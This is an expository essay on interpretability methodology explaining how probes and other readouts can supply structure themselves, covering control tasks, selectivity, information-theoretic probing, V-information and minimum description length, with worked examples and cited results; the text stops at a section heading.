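# When the Readout Rather Than the Model Supplies the Structure We Find

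## What a readout is and how it can supply the answer

A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. Each layer computes new lists from the previous ones, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next word. The lists in between are the model's activations. No engineer writes them and they carry no labels, so a researcher who wants to know whether a model distinguishes nouns from verbs, or true statements from false ones, needs a readout. A readout is anything that turns activations or behaviour into a result a person can read. The target model is the model the researcher is making a claim about.

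The most common readout is a probe, a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a property from activations. A reward head does something similar for preferences by turning the activations for an answer into a score for how good the answer is. Some readouts are whole language models that describe another model's activations in words. A benchmark's scoring rule is also a readout, since it turns behaviour into a reported result. So is extra training meant to bring out an ability that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal.

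Each of these has its own adjustable parameters, knowledge from earlier training, or assumptions about what an answer must look like. A pattern in the result can come from these rather than from the target model. Such a pattern is imported structure, which would appear even if the target model lacked it.

### A probe for parts of speech

To look for parts of speech such as noun, verb and adjective in a language model, a researcher runs sentences through the model, records the activations at each word, and pairs them with the tags that human annotators gave the same words. The researcher then fits a probe on part of this data, without changing the language model, and reports the probe's accuracy on the rest.

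The simplest probe is linear and computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and softmax turns the resulting totals into a probability for each tag. A nonlinear probe adds one or more layers between the activations and the output, so it can learn many more input-output mappings. The range of mappings that a readout can learn is its capacity. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f the target model, D_O the data that trained the model and D_P the data that trained the probe. The score therefore depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the target model and its training data.

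Belinkov dates the earliest work of this kind to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to the layers of image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers, which take a reading without disturbing what they measure. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggested that a probe is more like a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. Their linear probe used the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and got 97.2 percent of English part-of-speech tags right, choosing from 45 tags. They asked whether this accuracy means that ELMo encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has "just learned the task".

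### The argument

Their question generalises to any readout. Write S for the structure that a researcher reports and M for the target model.

1. A readout recovers S from M with a good score.
2. The readout had another source of S.
3. The score would have been about as good if M had lacked S.
4. So the score does not show that M has S.

The conclusion is only that this score gives no reason to believe that M has S; M may still have it. The second premise is usually easy to grant, since training a probe on labels gives it another source. But a readout with another source may still succeed because of the model, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise, the counterfactual one.

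Controls test the counterfactual premise by measuring the readout's score in a case where S is missing or where only the readout could supply it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language models during their initial training, uses several: a probe on the network before any training, probes on shuffled or random labels, a probe that sees only which tokens the prompt contains, and a probe on a table of random numbers as large as the activations. In the tagging case, Hewitt and Liang applied the same linear probe to a network with untrained context-processing layers running on ELMo's ordinary word vectors. It scored 96.3 percent, so the 97.2 percent score is weak evidence that ELMo learned parts of speech from context. Hewitt and Liang still argued, using random-label controls, that ELMo's second layer does carry such information, even though the probe's accuracy there was only 96.6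 percent.

A likelihood ratio states the same point in degrees:

P(score | M has S) / P(score | M lacks S)

A researcher multiplies their prior odds that M has S by this ratio to get the posterior odds. A high score makes the numerator large, but only a control gives information about the denominator.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model tracks some grammatical property, and counts 95 percent probe accuracy as a pass. A flexible probe would pass on 90 percent of models that track the property and 60 percent of models that don't. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a pass raises the researcher's confidence from 50 percent to 60. A more restricted probe might also pass on 90 percent of models that track the property, but on only 3 percent of those that don't. The ratio is then 30, and a pass raises confidence to about 97 percent, even though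 the published accuracy could be the same for both probes. With the flexible probe, a failure would change the researcher's confidence more than a pass would, lowering it to 20 percent, because the ratio for a failure is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

Chance alone is not an adequate baseline for a readout. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics showed a dead salmon "responding" to photographs of people. Those responses disappear once the analyst corrects for the number of comparisons. The paper reports a counterpart in AI. When a language model with entirely random weights was given 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe still predicted above chance whether a sentence was positive or negative. The paper considers cases harder when an effect is large relative to chance but unremarkable relative to a randomised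 network.

### Three routes for imported structure

A readout can learn the task from its labels. The word "the" is almost always a determiner, so a probe that can identify each word from the activations can memorise a tag for it. The tags then come from the annotators, and the target model contributes only the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang add that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a probe with enough capacity and plenty of labelled examples can learn any task.

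A readout can also supply knowledge from its own earlier training. Suppose some activations reveal only that a text mentions the Eiffel Tower. A language model that describes activations in words can report that the text is about Paris, because its own training data placed the tower there, whether or not the target model's did. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a describing model may reconstruct the target model's input and then infer an explanation from it, and they cite recent studies that found such shortcuts severe and widespread. Because the describing model needs no labels for the case at hand, shuffling labels, the natural check on a probe, can miss the problem.

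The form of some readouts imposes the pattern on any data. A clustering algorithm set to find five groups will return five groups from any cloud of points. A utility scale fitted to a list of choices will assign every option a value, even if the chooser chose at random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes a less obvious case, in which researchers obtained apparently interpretable features from language models with random weights by using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a few active features at a time. Causal abstraction, another method, explains a network by mapping its activations onto the steps of a simpler algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map may take any form, then any network can be mapped onto any algorithm, under assumptions they regard as reasonable. Under those conditions,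 finding such a map is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

A related error, called a confound, comes from the data rather than the readout. A confound is a surface property that correlates with the property of interest. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, a probe for truth can score well by recovering length. The activations do carry length, and the mistake is calling it truth. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for the height of whatever object the instruction names. If every instruction names a red mug, the probe may simply track the red mug, and switching to a blue bowl will expose this. The remedy is better data rather than a limit on the probe's capacity, since a confound is often the easiest property to read.

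### Present, accessible and used

"The model has S" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. Belinkov found that papers on probing referred to quality, readability and usability, often without defining them.

Saying that information about the tags is present in a layer is a weak claim. It means only that some method could recover the information from the activations. The data processing inequality implies that no layer can contain more information about the tags than the sentence itself does. A layer that preserves the whole sentence contains just as much, even in an untrained network.

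Information is accessible if a simple readout can recover it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it accessible with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file as raw code. The code has at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time. In their measurements on ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe for the image's category had an error rate of 99 percent at the input and 31 percent after the last block of layers. The layers cannot have added information, but they changed its format so that the probe could recover more of it.

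How accessible a property is also depends on how the researcher states it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. When researchers instead probed for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 percent. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a property, and a good score may also be weak evidence that it does.

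Information is used if the model's own later computation depends on it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this a condition of representation. Activations must bear information about a property, and the system must use that information for its task. Activations can meet the first condition without meeting the second. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examined a speech model tuned to identify speakers. A probe could recover speech sounds from the model's top layers, but when the researchers reconstructed those layers from known features, speech sounds accounted for almost none of the variation. This does not prove that the model ignores speech sounds, but it is a reason not to assume that whatever a probe can find must matter. Testing use directly requires changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour.

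### Two bits and their exclusive-or

We can draw these distinctions exactly in a very small model that copies two input bits, a and b, so its activations are (a, b). A researcher probes the activations for the exclusive-or of a and b, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. All four inputs are equally common.

| a | b | Exclusive-or | Linear probe: is a + b > 0.5? | Nonlinear probe |
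|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

A linear probe can get at most three of the four rows right. It outputs 1 when ua + vb + c > 0, for some weights u and v and a constant c. Getting the two middle rows right requires u + c > 0 and v + c > 0, which add up to u + v + 2c > 0. Getting the top and bottom rows right requires c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0, which add up to u + v + 2c ≤ 0 and so contradict the first pair.

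A nonlinear probe with two hidden units gets all four cases right. One unit computes max(0, a + b), the other computes max(0, a + b − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second, which equals the exclusive-or. The probe has done the whole calculation. Testing it on fresh data would not reveal this, because its rule is correct on every possible input. The exclusive-or is present in the activations, since a and b determine it, but a linear probe cannot access it, and the model, which only copies, never uses it. In the terms of Barez and colleagues, the property is computable from the representation but not encoded in it.

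A second model might compute the exclusive-or itself and store it as a third number. The nonlinear probe scores four out of four on both models, so it cannot distinguish them. The linear probe scores three on the copying model and four on the second, which illustrates the argument for simple probes. But a linear probe can also score four out of four on a model that never computed the exclusive-or. If a model stores a, b and their product ab, perhaps for some unrelated purpose, the probe can combine them as a + b − 2ab, which equals the exclusive-or.

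Hewitt and Liang suspected something similar in real probes. Their nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, though the annotators had labeled it singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They hypothesized that the nonlinear probe had found separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, and had combined them itself.

### The same dispute in neuroscience

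Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier, when they began training classifiers on brain scans. In 2005 Kamitani and Tong cautioned that results from nonlinear methods might reflect the tuning of the algorithm rather than that of the brain. Linear classifiers seemed safer, partly because a downstream neuron could plausibly perform the same weighted sum. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argued that even a linear classifier's success doesn't establish what the neural activity represents, because the classifier will exploit almost any difference between conditions. They called the inference they rejected the decoder's dictum. In one study a classifier reached 86 percent accuracy in the primary visual cortex and only 65 percent in a region specialised for motion, although most cells in the specialised region encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of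 those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. A decoder's failure can also mislead, since decoders could not recover the identity of faces from scans of a monkey brain region where recordings from single neurons show it strongly.

*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Decoding worked because one scheme maps systematically onto the other, not because the system used both. *Canonical template tracking*, a later paper on brain-imaging methods, still holds to the dictum that above-chance decoding reveals the content of brain representations. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that AI researchers have no consensus on how powerful a probe should be, and reports linear and nonlinear probes side by side.

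AI researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists, who cannot scramble a brain's wiring and scan it again. An AI researcher can randomise a network's weights, stop its training early or shuffle a probe's labels, often with little effort, and so measure what a readout would score without the structure.

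## Random-label controls and selectivity

A researcher can randomise a probe's labels by example or by word. If each example gets its own random label, nothing predicts the labels of new examples, so even a very flexible probe will score at chance on them. If each word keeps one random label wherever it appears, a probe can learn the labels by memorising the words. Hewitt and Liang used fixed word labels in their control because they wanted to measure how much a probe can memorise.

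A probe that memorises word labels can hide a model's failure to distinguish two classes. Hewitt's blog post on the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, gives the example of an invented language whose words linguists sort into three classes, Q, R and S, while a model's activations separate Q from the rest but group R and S together. A probe given only this grouping would confuse R with S, but one that can also identify each word may memorise which words are R and which are S, so its results no longer show the confusion.

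### Building a control task

A word type is a word in the abstract, such as "run", and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. Hewitt and Liang build the control task for part-of-speech tagging as follows.

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, independently of the other types. Common tags get a higher chance, so that the random labels are about as frequent as the real ones.
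3. Relabel every token in the training and test data with the tag of its type, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the new labels, and score it on the test sentences.

A random-label control gives each word a random tag that stays the same in every context. If "run" gets the determiner tag, it counts as a determiner in both "they run" and "a long run". The target model can't have learned these labels, because they are random. The similarity between "dog" and "cat" doesn't help a probe either, because their labels are independent. A probe can succeed only by recovering each word's identity from the activations and storing a label for it. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

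Dependency edges need a different construction. In a dependency tree, each word attaches to a parent. In "the dog barked", for example, "the" attaches to "dog", and "dog" to "barked". The probe has to pick out the parent's position, but sentences differ in length, so a fixed random position would not always exist. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assign each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

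A probe cannot memorise the control label of a word that is absent from its training data, so the ceiling on control accuracy is the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training, plus the share guessed correctly from the rest. If training covers 97 percent of the test tokens and guessing is right for a tenth of the others, the ceiling is 97.3 percent. The real task has no such ceiling, because context often reveals the tag of an unfamiliar word. A probe that has memorised everything it could may therefore still have a selectivity slightly above zero.

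### What the control showed about ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's first layer using the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of parsed English. The simplest probe for edges is bilinear, meaning it scores each pair of words by combining their activations through a single learned matrix.

| Probe | Tags: real | Tags: control | Tags: selectivity | Edges: real | Edges: control | Edges: selectivity |
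|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (tags) or bilinear (edges) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its score by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that even the 0.1 points may come from the probe's greater capacity. On edges, the probe with a hidden layer did slightly better with random rules than with real grammar. Linear probes also memorise a good deal, as the score of 71.2 percent on arbitrary labels shows. The paper's text gives a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, but its results table gives that figure for the version with dropout and 6.6 for the default.

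Dropout, which sets random inputs and hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe. It helped linear and bilinear probes but did little for those with hidden layers. Researchers normally use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but a memorised label works equally well in training and test sentences, so a narrow gap doesn't mean that a probe has memorised little.

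Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. Real tagging accuracy was 97.2 percent, control accuracy fell to 80.6, and selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Ten units seem enough to learn the regularities of tagging but too few to memorize a long list of exceptions. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for tags, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list, but it greatly reduced real accuracy on edges.

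The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Several earlier studies had found that probes tagged better from the first layer than from the second. The linear probe's results, with the untrained network from the previous section for comparison, were:

| Activations | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
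| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the second's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang propose that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it as a shortcut to the tag. They also argue that probes on the second layer, where word identity is harder to recover than in the untrained network, must rely on something ELMo learned. The blog post says only that the result reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better. The ranking does not reverse for edges with a bilinear probe, where the first layer has higher accuracy and slightly higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

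The argument about the second layer has a gap. A layer could make individual words harder to tell apart and still preserve which words are similar. Random labels would then be hard to fit, but the real tags would remain easy to fit because similar words tend to share a tag. The probe could still be predicting tags from the word itself, without using context.

### Why a permutation test is weaker

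In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels over all the examples, retrains the probe and scores it on held-out data. A flexible probe may fit the shuffled training labels perfectly, but its held-out score stays near chance whatever its capacity. The test can therefore rule out luck, or a high score that comes from one label being very common, but not the possibility that the probe computed the answer itself.

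The nonlinear probe on the two-bit copying model from the previous section illustrates this. Suppose the data contain each of the four inputs many times. Shuffling the labels leaves each input labeled 1 about half the time, so the probe's accuracy on held-out examples is about 50 percent, compared with 100 percent with the real labels. The probe passes the permutation test by about 50 points, although the model never computed the exclusive-or.

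A control task would give each of the four inputs a fixed random label. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible labelings, and a probe with two hidden units can learn all of them. The probe has 100 percent control accuracy and zero selectivity, so it fails the control.

The linear probe can memorise 14 of the 16 labelings, because a straight line can separate the 1s from the 0s in each of them. The exceptions are the exclusive-or and its opposite, where the best possible score is three out of four. The average control accuracy is therefore (14 × 100 + 2 × 75)/16, or about 97 percent. The probe's real accuracy on the exclusive-or is 75 percent, so its selectivity is about −22 percentage points.

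With so few inputs, the control can also fail a model that has the structure. The previous section's other model computes the exclusive-or and stores it as a third number, so its four inputs sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, where a plane can separate any two-way labeling. The linear probe scores 100 percent on both tasks, so its selectivity is zero. In general, a linear probe on d activations can fit any two-way labeling of d + 1 inputs, unless the inputs line up in a special way. A control task is informative only with many more distinct inputs than that. Datasets built from a few hundred names or places may have too few, since one layer of a language model often has thousands of activations.

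The two controls sometimes share a name. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, cites Hewitt and Liang but builds its "control tasks" by randomly permuting the targets ten times. If each place occurs only once and the test places are new, memorising the permuted targets would not help a probe on the test set. A large gap between the real and permuted scores would then not be evidence that the probe has low capacity.

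### What selectivity misses

Selectivity accounts for a probe's ability to memorise arbitrary labels for words, but a probe can score well in other ways without the model having the structure in question. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which uses a control task of Hewitt and Liang's kind, therefore overstates what selectivity does when it describes it as isolating the contribution of linguistic knowledge encoded in the model.

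A probe can predict tags by using what words have in common. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, probed sparse-autoencoder features from the language model Llama-3-8B. Accuracy was 0.88 with real tags and 0.54 when each word type was given a random tag, and they concluded that word identity plays a minor role. Yet a probe on the model's input embeddings, which depend only on the token and not its context, also reached 0.88, so word identity might account for the whole score. A trained model's embeddings tend to place similar words close together, so a probe can learn which regions contain nouns without memorising each noun. Random labels remove that regularity, so the control score understates the accuracy a probe can reach from word identity alone.

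The control also fails to detect confounds, for a similar reason. If a probe for truth actually detects the length of the statements, its control accuracy will be low and its selectivity high, because length doesn't help predict random labels. On this measure, the probe would look better than one that used a real signal for truth but also did some memorising.

Control accuracy depends on the target model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) compared ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a readout that trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens and takes the answer from the model's next-token prediction. They then repeated the comparison with GPT-2's parameters reset at random.

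| Readout | Trained GPT-2: real | Trained: control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The prefix ranks last by selectivity on the trained model but first when judged on the random model, because its accuracy there is barely better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6 percent), so it seems to learn little on its own. Control accuracy was lower on the random model for all three readouts, and it fell most for the prefix. Li and colleagues concluded that the control measures the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relies on this, since they kept the probe fixed and changed the activations. A low control score could therefore come from a weak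 probe or from activations in which words are hard to identify.

### When the test words are new

If no test word appears in training, control accuracy can be no better than chance. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used such a split in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to study why language models miscount letters. Their linear probes predicted how often a given letter occurs in a word, and each word appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets. They argue in an appendix that control tasks serve no purpose here, because memorising the training words would not help a probe with new ones.

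This is right for whole words, but models break many words into smaller tokens, which different words can share. A probe could memorise that the ending "ness" contains two s's and apply this to words it has never seen. Datta and colleagues also ran a version in which no token appears in more than one set, which prevents this. Neither split controls for confounds such as word length. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could beat chance by recovering length.

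Predicting numbers rather than categories creates further difficulties. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models, which are open language models with saved checkpoints. In five of the tasks, a linear probe predicted a statistic of an n-gram (one to three consecutive tokens), such as the log-probability of a token given the one before it. For the control, they assigned a random value to each n-gram rather than each word. They kept the test n-grams out of the training set so that the probe could not succeed by memorising values.

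They scored these probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. The control R² was negative throughout training, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real score, and above 1 for some tasks. With this split, the control works like a permutation test. To measure memorisation, they would have to score the control probe on n-grams that also occur in training.

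Two grammatical tasks, predicting a word's distance from its parent and its depth in the dependency tree, instead had negative selectivity at every checkpoint. Both properties depend heavily on the rest of the sentence, whereas the random labels depend only on the word, which is easy to recover. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained, and since control scores barely changed, the rise came from better predictions of the real labels. A model can therefore be learning a property even when selectivity is negative. It is also unsafe to compare selectivity between tasks that depend on context to different degrees.

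### Is low capacity an arbitrary demand?

Selectivity favours restricted probes, but not everyone agrees that probes should be restricted. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing should estimate how much information activations carry about a property. They see limits on probe capacity as "artificial constraints" because the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. They also call the choice between a representation that encodes linguistic structure and a probe that has learned the task a "false dichotomy".

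Hewitt and Liang's work, published a year earlier, already suggests an answer based on ease of extraction. Their paper cites the argument that probes should look for easily accessible information. The blog post includes this in the hypothesis being tested, which is that a particular family of functions, such as linear ones, can predict the property better from the activations than from a baseline. It adds that nobody would say a camera has learned to classify images just because a neural network can learn to classify its photographs. On this view, the limit on capacity is part of the claim, which is about what information is accessible rather than what is present.

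This is a good reason to have some limit, but it doesn't determine which one. A language model's later layers are not linear, so there is no special reason to make linear accessibility the standard. It can also be too strict. After Hewitt and Liang tuned their probes for selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers still found 92.8 percent of dependency edges, compared with 91.0 percent for the bilinear probe. They took this as a sign that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. They don't propose a sufficient level of selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction needs a more formal definition, and a difference between two accuracies does not provide one.

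## Information content and description length

Pimentel and colleagues start from a definition of what a probe should measure. The entropy H(T) of a label T is the average number of bits it takes to state the label to someone who knows nothing about the word. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average number of bits that someone who already has the activations R still needs. The difference between them is the mutual information:

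I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper bound. A probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gives to the correct label, and it breaks down as follows:

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The KL term, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, p. For English part-of-speech tags, H(T) is 3.61 bits, and the best probe on a multilingual version of BERT, a 2018 language model, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. By this estimate, the activations carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A better probe would shrink the KL term and bring the estimate closer to the true value, which is why Pimentel and colleagues object to limiting the probe's capacity.

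### Why the sentence already settles the answer

The same definition leads to an awkward result:

1. A network computes its activations from the sentence S and nothing else. By the data-processing inequality, computation cannot add information, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).
2. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations determine the sentence, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).
3. The two quantities are therefore equal.

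The amount of information then depends on the language and its annotators, and is the same for every network that satisfies the second step. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, under their own definition, looking for syntax in a model's activations is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

They supported the second step with a counting argument. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible activations, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of this claim for decoder-only transformers, the design most current language models use. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts produce different activations at the last token, before training and after any finite number of training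 steps. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads text in both directions, and rounding the numbers inside a network can create collisions.

Nikolaou and colleagues also give a procedure for recovering the text. At each position, it tries possible tokens until one reproduces the activations, then moves to the next position. It needs the target model to check each guess. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly describes the problem as having one correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

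### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and they built it by altering the activations rather than the labels. A control function c discards part of what the activations carry, and the gain G is the information lost:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Their control functions keep only the word's identity, representing each word by the same vector in every sentence. One version uses fastText, a collection of pretrained word vectors. Another starts from random vectors and trains them along with the probe. In both cases, the gain measures what context adds beyond the word itself.

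They estimated the gain in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. On part-of-speech tags, BERT beat fastText in only five languages, by 0.5 percent (Czech) to 8.8 percent (Korean) of the tags' entropy. On dependency edge labels, BERT beat fastText in all eleven, but by at most 12 percent.

For Turkish part-of-speech tags, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because a perfect predictor never does worse with more information. The estimate was negative because the probe on BERT was further from perfect than the probe on fastText. With perfect probes, the gain would measure how much context helps to identify a Turkish word's part of speech. The negative estimate instead reflects how hard it is to learn the tags from BERT's activations with limited data, which the definition of the gain leaves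 out.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same equations to defend Hewitt and Liang's question of whether a representation encodes structure or the probe has learned the task. They argued that a low cross-entropy can come from informative activations or from a probe with a small KL term, and that the score alone does not separate the two. This is correct, but a small KL term only means that the probe extracts nearly all the information about T in the activations, and the cross-entropy still cannot fall below H(T | R).

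Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. If the researcher scores both by cross-entropy, each estimates information with an error equal to the difference between two KL terms, plus a constant for control tasks. To show that the errors match, they assume that the random labels are independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the activations, because each word fixes its label and the word can be recovered from the activations. Selectivity measures how well a probe can learn those labels.

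Their experiment also gives the equivalence little support. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same control correlate about as weakly (0.06 to 0.18). With correlations this low, the two controls would often select different probes.

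### Information that a limited probe can use

An intercepted message in code may determine an enemy's plans completely and still be useless to anyone who cannot break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue that a measure of information should take account of the observer's abilities. They describe the observer by a predictive family V, the set of predictors it may use, which must include the option of ignoring the input. They then define:

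H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected value of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ means that the predictor gets no input. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, V-information equals the unnormalised R².

V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the plans, but it greatly increases what a reader can use. The two-bit models from the first section are an exact example. Let V be the linear probes that output a probability, and let Y be the exclusive-or of a and b. The mutual information with Y is one bit in both models. On the model that only copies its inputs, the best such probe gives every row a probability of one half, so the log loss is still one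 bit per label and the V-information is zero. (A linear threshold can get three rows out of four right, but a confident mistake on the fourth adds at least as much loss as the other rows reduce.) On the model that stores the exclusive-or as a third number, a linear probe can have a loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information is one bit.

Networks differ in how much information they make usable, which answers the objection that probing can reveal nothing about a model. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the concept of usable information to comparisons between networks. It also uses a conditional version that counts only the information that activations add to another variable.

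V-information still depends on the choice of V, which Xu and colleagues regard as an advantage because it makes the assumption explicit. A more serious limitation for probing is that the definition uses the best predictor in the family, regardless of how much data is needed to find it. A family large enough to include a lookup table covering every word therefore gets a perfect score even when the word labels are random.

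### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also account for the effort of finding the predictor. Suppose Alice has the activations and labels for a dataset, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels and no probe, n labels take n log₂ K bits. If Alice and Bob already shared a trained probe, she would need only −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits, which is the probe's total cross-entropy. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must also include enough bits for him to obtain it. The description length is the total number of bits in the message.

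The variational code pays for the probe openly. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over the probe's weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β. The length of the code is:

KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The KL term is the number of bits needed to describe the weights. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions needs little precision, so it takes few bits. Voita and Titov chose a form of α that also removes unnecessary units, which let them see how large a probe each task required.

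The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, random seed and training method, and divide the data into blocks ending at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n.

1. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels that Bob now has.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has everything.

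The length is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. A probe that learns from few examples makes the later blocks cheap.

This example uses 16 labels from two classes, split into blocks that end at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th labels. One task follows a simple rule, and the other gives each word an arbitrary label that the probe must memorise. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

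| Labels sent | Rule: probability of correct label | Rule: bits | Arbitrary: probability of correct label | Arbitrary: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 9–16 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 3.32 |
| Total | | 3.67 | | 11.32 |

Suppose that after training on all 16 labels, both probes give each correct label a probability of 0.98. Their final scores are identical, and either probe could encode all the labels in 0.47 bits. Voita and Titov treat the rest of the online code as the bits needed to describe the probe, here about 3.2 for the rule and 10.9 for the arbitrary labels. Later work on fine-tuning uses a similar difference, called excess description length.

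### Real tags, random tags and random networks

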